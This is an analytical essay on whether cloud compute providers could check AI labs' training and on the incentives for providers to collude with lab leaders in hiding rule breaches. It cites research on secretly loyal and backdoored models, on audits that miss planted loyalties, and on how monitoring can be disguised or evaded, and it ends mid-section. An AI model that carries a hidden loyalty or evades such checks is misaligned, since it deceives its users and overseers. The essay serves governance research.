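# Collusion between AI lab leaders and their compute providers

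## What a cloud provider can check about a lab's training

Collusion between AI lab leaders and their compute providers is a secret agreement or understanding in which the provider's leaders help the lab's leaders conceal a breach of a training rule, by act or by silence. A lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains frontier AI models. Its compute provider is the company that owns or runs the data centres and chips the lab uses for training. A training rule is any binding limit on how a lab may train a model, whether set by law, by contract or by the lab's own policy. It may specify who must approve a training run and what the lab must record about it.

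Some proposals for governing AI would use the cloud provider as a check on the lab. The provider already counts the chips and meters the electricity, it can cut the lab off, and its staff do not answer to the lab's chief executive. But these advantages are of little use if the provider's leaders would rather help the lab's leaders than report them. There appears to be no documented case of a cloud provider helping a lab's executives evade training rules. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from the companies' incentives and commercial ties and from how suppliers in other industries have behaved.

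### Why anyone would check a lab's own leaders

Companies normally rely on their executives to enforce internal rules, so enforcement is weaker when an executive wants to break them. In AI, the most serious version of this worry is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group without users or auditors knowing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and consider leaders inside AI projects its most likely source.

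In Forethought's scenario, AI systems that obey the chief executive take over most of a lab's research. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors with the same loyalty, and eventually a government or an army uses one of them. No human engineer would need to know. Forethought concedes that this would be very hard today, because planting a loyalty takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would notice, but automated research would remove those colleagues.

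In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also name a company executive among the people a secretly loyal model might serve. They cite proof-of-concept loyalties in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and one deployed frontier model that systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. The deployed model is weak evidence of a plot, since such behaviour can arise unintentionally, but it shows that a publicly released model can favour one person without its users being told.

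Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. Among insiders, they single out senior leaders, who often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that ought to catch them. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that executives will be among the last people at a lab to be replaced by automation. Banerjee and Aarne also judge that simple backdoors, which a trigger phrase switches on, are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, which would be the worst form of the threat.

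In a small-scale experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that checks on the training data caught planted loyalties that tests of the finished models largely missed. Forethought gives two reasons to expect the same problem with frontier models: the auditors may have weaker AI than the lab they audit, and the best detection methods may need more access to the model's internals or training data than the lab allows. An auditor would therefore want evidence of how the model was trained, preferably from someone the executive does not employ, and the compute provider is the obvious candidate.

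### Four roles for the provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using providers in this way and gives them four roles. It compares a provider to a bank, which must identify its customers and keep records of their transactions, and to an airline, which must check its passengers and sometimes refuse to board them.

As a securer, the provider guards the buildings, hardware and network against thieves, which also protects the lab's models. As a record keeper, it stores data on who used which machines and for how long, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it compares the customer's actual use with what the customer declared and asks for an explanation where the two differ. As an enforcer, it refuses or withdraws computing power when the customer breaks a rule.

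Heim and colleagues suggest that if a rule required labs to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, the cloud provider could demand proof of the notice before releasing the chips. They are concerned with a lab that deceives the state, and they treat the lab as a single customer. But the provider could just as well demand proof that the lab's own board had approved the run, which would be a check on the chief executive. He could not then start a large unapproved run on rented machines unless he forged the approval or someone at the provider knowingly let the run proceed without it.

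### What the provider can and cannot see

How well a cloud provider can check a lab's training depends on what the provider knows. Heim and colleagues sorted the relevant data into five categories, based on conversations with providers and the providers' published privacy policies.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
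| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster level (many linked machines) | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node level (one machine) | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) | Normally no | The question does not arise |

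A provider can probably use the billing and technical data to tell what sort of job the machines are doing, especially whether they are training a model or running a finished one for users (inference). It can also estimate how much computation the job used. It cannot tell which data the lab trained on, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, without reading the lab's code and data. Providers promise not to do that except to keep the service running or when the law requires it. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that hide code and data from whoever runs the machine, might one day let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else.

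A provider can therefore police some training rules much better than others. It can check whether a lab has reported runs above a given size and, if somebody tells it which runs were approved, whether the lab obtained approval. It cannot check a ban on planting a loyalty in a model, because a violation would not show up on the bill. There the provider can offer only an independent count of the runs, which a board or regulator could compare with the lab's own list. This count is most reliable for the largest jobs. Heim and colleagues say classification is likely feasible for large-scale pre-training, the main and most expensive stage of training, and for large-scale inference, but they make no such claim for the smaller jobs that refine a model afterwards.

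Their worked example shows what the billing data can establish. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, meaning that the chips do 34% of the work they could do at full speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the sum is

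60,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.34 ≈ 1.59 × 10^11 chip-seconds at full speed.

To reach 10^26 operations, each chip must then have a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second. This is a cautious assumption, because the usual figure for the H100's dense 16-bit arithmetic is nearer 9.9 × 10^14. At that speed about 38,000 chips would be enough, which is the same order of magnitude.

The provider knows the number of chips and days from its own bill and the peak speed from the manufacturer, but it has to measure or assume utilisation. If it assumes 100%, the ceiling for the same lease rises to about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill can therefore show whether a customer was able to cross the threshold, which is useful because very few customers ever are. It can't show whether the customer did so, because the same lease could have held one giant run, a dozen modest ones or a chatbot service.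 Measurements from the machines narrow down the possibilities, but even a measured total is only an upper limit on any single run. If a lab rents from several providers, each sees only part of its computing, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to share some information with one another.

### Provider monitoring since 2024

The legal footing has weakened. The executive order behind the 10^26 example lasted only until January 2025, when the government rescinded it.

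Workload classification has improved since 2024, when Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy on an academic computing cluster. They warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could mean a false report to a regulator. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs). They used only readings such as power draw and temperature, taken once a second, and never saw the code or the data. About 3% of the non-training jobs still set off a false alarm, so the concern about false reports is smaller but remains. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

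Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who deceives the provider from a hardware operator who deceives the regulator, and for collusion this distinction matters more than their percentages. The provider's own readings are enough when the customer is the suspect, but when the operator is the suspect, the results hold only if something in the hardware stops the operator from switching off the readings or forging them. A provider that colludes is a dishonest operator, so much of the reassurance in the table above no longer applies. Billing data, for example, is nearly impossible for a customer to alter, but the provider produces it and could falsify it.

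Other researchers have tried to identify training without relying on what the operator reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip from outside and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a power meter on a whole facility. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% even against the strongest concealment they tried. Their data came entirely from simulation, and nobody has yet shown the same result on a working data centre. The test also looks for training at a site that has declared inference, so at a lab's main cluster it would only confirm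 the training that everyone expects.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference could stop being reliable for regulators as models gain more of their ability from computation during inference and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

### What counts as collusion

A provider's leaders could help conceal a lab's breach in three general ways. They could fail to report a breach they know about, keep false or incomplete records so that a later investigator finds nothing amiss, or supply computing power off the record, so that there is no longer an independent count of runs. Failing to report requires the least of them and would be the hardest to prove. Heim and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and lab are the same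 firm or close partners, and they propose extra outside scrutiny for such pairs.

Negligence can look like collusion from outside. A provider may keep poor logs, or its staff may miss a warning sign, without any agreement with the lab. Better monitoring tools can fix negligence, but they do little about a provider that would ignore them. An honest oversight is the likelier explanation when the job is small, but it is hard to believe that a company could lose track of 60,000 of its most expensive chips for three months.

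Ordinary confidentiality is not collusion. A provider that declines to read its customer's code is keeping its promise, and one that asks for a warrant before giving data to an official may be doing what the law requires. It becomes collusion when the provider's leaders know of a breach and have an understanding with the lab's leaders to use confidentiality as an excuse. A harder case is a provider that suspects a breach, has no duty to report it and prefers not to ask. Under the definition used here, that is collusion only if the lab's leaders are party to the arrangement.

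A provider may also act against the lab's leaders rather than collude with them, by stealing a model or tampering with a training run. Encryption keeps a prying provider from seeing the lab's work, but it also leaves an honest provider with less to report.

### Breaches for the company and breaches for its leaders

Breaches of training rules also differ in who gains from them. When a lab skips a required safety test to release a model a month sooner, its shareholders and staff benefit, and many people inside may know and tolerate it. A secret loyalty trained into a model serves the lab's leaders at the company's expense. If it were discovered, customers would leave and shareholders would lose money, so the leaders must hide it from their own board as carefully as from the state.

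Heim and colleagues say that a lab and its provider have an incentive to collude because both benefit from rapid progress. That explanation fits the skipped test but not the loyalty, which doesn't speed up progress or benefit the provider commercially. A provider that uses or resells the lab's models would be among those deceived. An executive who wanted help with the loyalty would have to offer the provider's leaders something else or mislead them about what they were helping with.

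Lab leaders might not find it difficult to mislead the provider's leaders. The provider normally has no access to the code or the data, and an unrecorded run draws the same power whatever the model is being trained to do. If the provider's leaders agreed to overlook the run because they thought it was a commercial shortcut, they could help conceal a secret loyalty without knowing it existed.

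## The incentives to collude or to report

Heim and colleagues argue that closely tied labs and providers have strong incentives to collude because they share an interest in rapid progress. Google trains on its own machines, OpenAI had close financial ties to its supplier Microsoft, and Anthropic had similar ties to Amazon. A rule that slows such a lab down therefore costs its provider money too.

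A provider might also lose by staying silent. A large cloud company has many other customers, and a scandal over false records could cost it more than the lab's business is worth. Heim and colleagues cite the inquiry that the US Federal Trade Commission opened into these partnerships in January 2024 as a sign of antitrust concern. The inquiry is evidence of close ties but not of false reporting. Whether close ties would lead to collusion depends on how the gains compare with the risks, and economists have a standard model for comparing them.

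### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

The model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. In the model, a principal owns a business, an agent does the work, and the principal pays a supervisor to observe the agent and report back. Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) goes through the model step by step.

Suppose that the principal owns a factory and the agent runs it. Output depends on how good the factory is and how hard the agent works, but the principal sees only the output. If the factory is good, the agent can slack off, produce what a bad factory would have produced and blame the factory. To make him work hard, the principal must pay him at least as much as he would gain from this trick. Mookherjee calls the extra pay an incentive rent. Its size is

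R = v(a) − v(a − d)

where a is the effort the principal asks for when the factory is bad, d is the extra output a good factory gives for the same effort, and v is what a given effort costs the agent. The pay for running a bad factory just covers v(a). An agent in a good factory could collect the same pay for d less effort and keep the difference.

The principal can save this money by hiring a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the factory's quality and sometimes finds nothing. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the supervisor shows that the factory is good, the agent loses his rent, so the agent would pay up to R for the supervisor's silence. A supervisor on a fixed salary has no financial reason to refuse. Tirole also assumes that the agent knows what the supervisor has found, and that the two can make a secret bargain that both will keep.

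The principal can respond by paying the supervisor a reward, s, whenever he produces proof of a good factory. The arrangement is collusion-proof, meaning that the supervisor always gains more by reporting than by staying silent, if

s > kR

A side payment is anything of value that the agent gives the supervisor for staying silent, and k is the share of that value left after the two hide the payment. If hiding wastes a fifth of the value, k is 0.8. In Tirole's original version, hiding the payment wastes nothing, so k is 1 and the reward must exceed the whole rent.

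The principal can also make R smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that v(a) is a²/20 and d is 5. If the principal asks for 8 units of effort in a bad factory, the agent in a good one has a rent of 3.2 − 0.45 = 2.75. If the principal asks for only 6, the rent falls to 1.75 and a smaller reward will keep the supervisor honest, though a bad factory then produces less. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) similarly concluded that the way to deal with regulators whom an industry might win over is to reduce what interest groups have at stake in regulation. For training rules, this might mean making an unrecorded run less valuable, for instance by barring a lab from selling any model that lacks a complete training record.

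The cost of relying on rewards depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk, because he finds proof only some of the time and so his rewards are uncertain. Mookherjee shows that the principal loses nothing if the supervisor is indifferent to risk, but must pay a cautious supervisor extra to accept the uncertainty.

Tirole's assumption that the supervisor cannot forge evidence fits a provider badly, because the provider writes its own billing records. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) studies a supervisor with "soft" information, which he cannot prove to anyone else. It finds that supervision is still valuable if the supervisor and the agent collude without knowing everything about each other. This is mildly encouraging, since a provider normally can't see what a lab is training its model to do. In a related paper, Faure-Grimaud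 and colleagues found that the cost of hiding a side payment varies with the size of the stake, the accuracy of the monitoring and the supervisor's dislike of risk, so a single fixed k is a simplification.

### Adding an outside auditor

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) model a principal who has access to a free internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and a paid external auditor, who does not collude. They show that the best contract may send in the external auditor at random. Mookherjee describes the external auditor's role as cross-checking the internal auditor's reports.

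A provider resembles the internal auditor because it is already on site and keeps the records. A government inspector who visits a random sample of data centres could be the external auditor. Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest, so their result applies to AI only if the inspector is independent of both the lab and the provider and can check the machines without relying on the provider's logs.

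They also found that punishing the manager more harshly raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A lab executive who faces prison over an unapproved run will pay more for silence than one who faces a reprimand. The threat may still stop him from starting the run, but if he starts it anyway, the provider is harder to keep honest. A penalty on the provider for its own silence doesn't have this drawback, because it raises the bribe the provider would demand without raising the amount the executive is willing to pay.

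A drawback of rewarding auditors for refusing bribes is that some would have refused anyway. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) considered a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so has to reward both to deter collusion. The principal can instead tolerate some collusion and accept weaker deterrence, which may be better where each offence does limited damage. Tolerating collusion would be a bad choice for secret loyalties, because a single undetected one could do enormous harm.

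### When reporting pays the provider

In Tirole's model the supervisor gains from silence only through the side payment. A provider may also own part of the lab and will usually want to keep it as a customer. The following condition adapts Tirole's to those circumstances; it is not a result from his paper. The provider gains more by reporting if

pF + W > kB + eG + M

The left-hand side is the expected penalty for silence plus any reward for reporting. The right-hand side is what the provider gains by staying silent. The figures in the table are invented.

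| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that someone else exposes the provider's silence | 10% |
| F | Penalty on the provider if that happens, including fines and lost customers | $4,000 million |
| W | Reward for reporting | $200 million |
| B | Largest side payment the lab's leaders can offer | $200 million |
| k | Share of its value left after hiding it | 0.5 |
| e | Provider's share in the lab | 10% |
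| G | Lab's value if the provider stays silent, minus its value if the provider reports | $5,000 million |
| M | Profit on the lab's business that the provider would lose by reporting | $400 million |

Suppose the lab has skipped a required safety test to release a model sooner. Reporting this is worth 400 + 200 = $600 million to the provider, while silence is worth 100 + 500 + 400 = $1,000 million, so the provider does better by staying silent. The side payment, at $100 million, is the smallest of the three gains from silence. Without it, silence would still be worth $300 million more than reporting, and investigators would find no bribe.

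If the provider owned no shares in the lab, silence would be worth $500 million, which is less than reporting would be worth. With these figures, a 2% stake would make the two equal. At the original 10% stake, the provider would report only if the chance of exposure rose above 20%, and at a 25% stake, only if it rose above about 39%.

These thresholds are somewhat too high because they assume that the provider keeps its gain on the shares and its profit from the contract even if someone later exposes the breach. In practice, it would probably lose both. If it did, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 16% for a 10% stake, and from 39% to about 27% for a 25% stake. Even then, the more of the lab the provider owns, the more likely discovery must be before reporting pays.

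Random inspections of the kind Kofman and Lawarree describe would raise p, the chance of exposure. If inspectors checked one lease in eight and never missed a breach, p in the example would rise from 10% to about 21%. That would be just enough to persuade a provider with a 10% stake to report, but not one with a 25% stake.

The example may set k too low. A manager who bribes an auditor in cash has to hide the cash, but a lab can reward its compute provider by ordering more computing power than it needs, or by paying a generous price for it, under a contract that both companies' lawyers have approved. Such a payment hardly needs hiding, so k could be close to 1.

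Heim and colleagues' proposals for closely tied companies would change different terms of the condition. Extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme would raise the chance of exposure. Making compliance a condition of a provider's operating licence, or of its access to the most advanced chips, would raise the penalty, perhaps far more than a fine could. Rules requiring independence between provider and customer, and antitrust limits on partnerships, would reduce the provider's equity stake and perhaps its dependence on one lab's business. A leniency programme, which spares the first party to confess, would increase the reward. Some providers may have another reason to report, because they train their own models and would benefit if a competitor got into trouble.

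When a lab owns its data centres, the supervisor and the agent belong to the same company, so they need no side payment to collude. For such labs, Heim and colleagues suggest measures including direct inspection by the regulator.

### Breaches that harm shareholders

The effect of a provider's equity stake in the lab can reverse when the breach serves the lab's leaders at the company's expense, as a secret loyalty to the chief executive would. The breach then harms the provider as a shareholder.

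G is then negative in the condition. Suppose leaving the loyalty in place would eventually cost the lab $5 billion more than exposing it now. With the other figures unchanged, a 10% stake gives its holder a $500 million incentive to report, instead of the earlier $500 million incentive to stay silent.

| Provider's stake | Value of silence, company-serving breach | Value of silence, leader-serving breach | Value of reporting |
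|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million | $600 million |
| 10% | $1,000 million | Nothing | $600 million |
| 25% | $1,750 million | −$750 million | $600 million |

The contract may also matter less here. A provider that reports a skipped test to a regulator angers the whole lab, but one that tells the lab's board about a secret loyalty may be helping the board. If the board removed the executive and kept the contract, M would be close to zero.

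All of this depends on when the provider finds out. If it finds out before the lab has released the model, reporting can prevent most of the damage. If millions of people already use the model, reporting may cause the collapse in value that shareholders fear, and staying silent may at least postpone it. G could then be positive even though the breach harms the company. A provider that expected to sell its shares before anyone else found out would have even more reason to keep quiet.

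The stake also gives no protection if the lab's chief executive passes the run off as a commercial shortcut. The provider's leaders will then think their silence is worth $1 billion to them when it is actually worth nothing, and they won't report him as they would have if he had told them the truth.

He may also offer more than an ordinary manager could. Someone who expects to control a powerful AI system can promise the provider's leaders a share of that control, which they might value more than any sum in the table. But no court would enforce the promise, and he would need them less once he controlled the system. Tirole's assumption that both sides will keep their bargain is therefore least plausible here.

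### The people who decide

Particular people at the provider decide whether to report, and they may gain from a choice that hurts the company. In the example of the 10% stake and the leader-serving breach, silence costs the provider $600 million compared with reporting. A manager who owns 0.01% of the provider bears only $60,000 of that cost. A well-paid job at the lab, or an investment in a company he owns, could easily be worth more to him. The lab's leaders may therefore be able to win him over for much less than they would need to compensate the provider.

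Personal incentives can also favour reporting. In Tirole's model, reporting is the uncertain choice because the reward depends on finding proof. For a provider's executive, silence may be the riskier choice, since he keeps his bonus if nobody finds out but may lose his career or go to prison if somebody does. A cautious executive might therefore report even when the company would expect to do better by staying silent. A fine on the company would not have this effect, especially if he expected to leave before it was due.

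Tirole's assumption of an explicit bargain also fits this case poorly, because the leaders of two companies that depend on each other may not need to discuss terms. If everyone knows that awkward questions would endanger a large contract, a hint may be enough. Such a tacit understanding leaves no payment or message to find, which makes it even harder to distinguish from negligence.

The provider could also avoid acquiring the evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, rather than to hide what the monitoring found. They concluded that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. The danger is therefore smaller for a giant training run, which shows up in bills the provider has to prepare anyway, than for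 smaller jobs, which a provider could detect only by collecting and analysing extra readings. A reward for evidence also does little if the provider's leaders have agreed not to look for any, so a rule would have to require the monitoring.

Secrecy becomes harder to keep as more people learn the secret. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. For n people, the chance that at least one of them talks is

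1 − 0.98ⁿ

With five people, this is about 10%, the figure used in the example. With 12, it is about 22%, which is enough to make a provider with a 10% stake report a company-serving breach. With 50, it is about 64%. These people might include engineers, billing staff and lawyers, and any of them might want a payment of their own.

The formula probably overstates the danger to the conspirators. They would choose people they trusted, and colleagues tend to stay silent as a group. Most of the staff could do their jobs without understanding what they were helping to hide. An engineer who connects 10,000 chips for a customer has no particular reason to know that the lab's board never approved the run. If the agreement is tacit, perhaps only the few people senior enough to have raised the alarm would know about it. Automation could reduce the number further, since a data centre run largely by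 AI systems would have fewer employees to notice an unrecorded job.

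## Equity stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Three of the largest cloud providers have invested in labs whose training they would have to monitor. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and a smaller stake in Anthropic. Amazon has invested in both labs, and Google has invested in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to the labs they have invested in. A partnership can affect whether the provider would gain by reporting a breach, how much it knows about the lab, and how much influence it has there.

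### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. By October 2025 Microsoft's total investment had reached about $13.8 billion. OpenAI's business arm then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. The next day Microsoft told investors that it had "roughly 10Xed our investment". OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Microsoft got a licence to use OpenAI's technology until 2032.

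Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has since fallen to about 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of Microsoft's latest filing. Microsoft gave no reason, but the stake probably fell because OpenAI issued new shares to other investors. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reported that Microsoft did not join the funding round of up to $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion. At that valuation, a 24% stake is worth about $175 billion, so Microsoft has more money at stake than before despite its smaller share.

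A second agreement, in April 2026, ended Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell its models through any cloud. It also has contracts for computing power with Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so Microsoft no longer sees all of OpenAI's computing.

The April agreement also capped OpenAI's total revenue-share payments to Microsoft until 2030. The rate is reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed it. HotHardware puts the cap at $38 billion and the saving to OpenAI at an estimated $97 billion, so uncapped payments would total $135 billion. On those figures, the cap greatly weakens Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's extra sales. At 20%, uncapped payments of that size imply a revenue forecast of $675 billion, but OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion. It could fall 70% short of the forecast and still pay Microsoft the full amount. If OpenAI skipped a safety test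 to release a model a month early, Microsoft might be paid slightly sooner, but it probably wouldn't be paid more in total.

Microsoft's other income from OpenAI has been growing fast. It was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show*. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, though less than 10% of its total revenue. In the following quarter, to 30 September, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted from the quarterly filing that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. At the end of September, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier purchases.

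It is unclear how much of this is profit, because Microsoft does not separate OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which cost it little to earn, from OpenAI's cloud fees, which pay for expensive data centres. But even if only a tenth of the money were profit, a year at the latest rate would yield $4 billion, ten times the contract profit in the earlier worked example. The penalty for silence would therefore have to be much larger. Microsoft also has future business to protect. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracted commercial revenue, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*.

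Microsoft also counts its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own earnings, as Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* explains. The investment reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and added $7.6 billion in the next, largely because OpenAI's reorganisation raised the stake's book value. Microsoft (2026) separately publishes a profit figure that leaves out these effects, which was $30.9 billion instead of $38.5 billion for the quarter to December 2025. Managers might want to protect such gains, but they have less reason to if investors judge them on the lower figure.

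### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The fullest account of the Anthropic partnerships is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which draws on internal documents that the FTC ordered five companies to hand over. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to public announcements and press reports. Both reportedly held non-voting shares. In return, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. These figures are from January 2025 and don't reliably show Amazon's or Google's current stakes or contracts.

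Both providers also design AI chips that customers can use only through that provider's cloud. Anthropic was helping Amazon develop future generations of its Trainium chip. A lab that writes its software for one company's chips cannot easily move to another's. Any scheme that uses chips to verify their own workload would also require people to trust the provider that designed them.

Microsoft and Amazon now each hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. Bort (2026), in *Microsoft logs $3.2B from Anthropic investment, but OpenAI was a mixed bag*, reported that Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026 and marked its OpenAI stake down by $600 million. Amazon took part in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.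 Windows Central puts its contribution at $30 billion, which would be roughly 4% of the company, but reports of the amount differ.

| Provider and lab | Investment | Lab's spending commitment to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About $13.8 billion by October 2025, now a stake of about 24% | A further $250 billion (October 2025) |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | $5 billion (November 2025) | $30 billion (November 2025) |
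| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion (by January 2025) | At least $4 billion (by January 2025) |
| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion (by January 2025) | At least $3 billion (by January 2025) |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $30 billion according to Windows Central (February 2026); reports differ | $38 billion according to HotHardware |

AI labs would struggle to avoid these conflicts by choosing a different provider. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market, and that the parent companies of these cloud businesses also invest in, buy from and compete with the firms that rent from them.

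### What the partners learn about a lab

The partners that the FTC studied could learn much more about a lab than an ordinary provider can from billing and technical data. At least one partnership let staff spend most of their time working inside the other company, and one company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Several providers had access to some of the labs' core technology, including model specifications and development methods. At least one provider received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. Another wrote that the partnership let it see several years ahead what infrastructure an AI lab would need.

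At least one partnership also let the provider's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When Microsoft gave up the seat, it said OpenAI would continue to brief it in regular meetings with stakeholders. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and investor, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. The FTC anonymised or blacked out many of the other details, so it is often impossible to tell which provider had which right. Its staff also noted that providers differed in how far they used their rights.

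This knowledge is valuable to a supervisor. An engineer who helps speed up a training run knows more about it than anyone could learn from a power meter, and might notice that the run does not match what the board approved. A lab's chief executive would also find it harder to pass off a secret loyalty as a commercial shortcut if the provider's staff were working on the model. But the chief executive could keep them away from that run, since the lab normally decides which projects visitors may join.

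But the provider gains this access by becoming the lab's business partner. Its engineers share the lab's deadlines, and its sales staff depend on the lab's releases. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud. A training rule that delayed the lab's model would therefore delay the provider's product too.

A lab might reward a provider for silence through its cloud contract, and an outsider who does not know the usual price would be unlikely to recognise the side payment. According to the FTC's evidence, some labs received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, but FTC staff could not tell how these compared with the discounts that other customers negotiated privately. Ramzanali describes private discounts and cloud credits as normal in this market.

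One provider's documents, however, show that it expected to at least recover its spending if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. A provider in that position loses less by reporting its customer. But the documents date from a period when chips were scarce, and it is doubtful whether Microsoft could quickly find other buyers for $250 billion of services.

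The information above describes three partnerships as they stood in September 2024. Commissioner Ferguson, in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), supported publishing the staff's findings but urged readers to skip their discussion of what the partnerships might lead to, which he considered speculation. His objection does not cover the contract terms described here. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

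### What competition authorities tested

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships and sent none to an in-depth investigation. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' combined share of supply were too small. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect the lab's commercial policy. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control of it, so there was no new merger to review.

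These decisions are little help in judging whether any of the providers would be an honest supervisor. Someone choosing a supervisor needs to know how much the provider would lose if the lab got into trouble, but the CMA examined how much influence the provider had over the lab. The size of Anthropic's UK sales has no bearing on the provider's potential loss.

Non-voting shares reassure a competition authority because the holder can't use them to direct the lab. But they lose as much value as voting shares if a regulator stops the lab from releasing a model. A provider that holds them therefore has a financial reason to stay silent about a breach that helps the lab, and it has no vote to remove the executive responsible. A provider with no shares and a contractual right to veto any unapproved run would be a better supervisor, even though it might worry a competition authority.

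Auditing rules come closer to the right test. In the United States, an accounting firm may not own shares in a company it audits, even if those shares give it little influence. No such rule covers cloud providers and their customers. Ramzanali proposes that Congress impose structural separation on the cloud industry, which would force companies to split their cloud business from activities that conflict with it. He wants to promote competition, but a separation that barred providers from owning labs would also remove the motive that equity gives them to stay silent about a secret loyalty. It might also remove much of their inside knowledge of the labs and the reason they have, as shareholders, to expose a secret loyalty.

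### One dominant provider or several rivals

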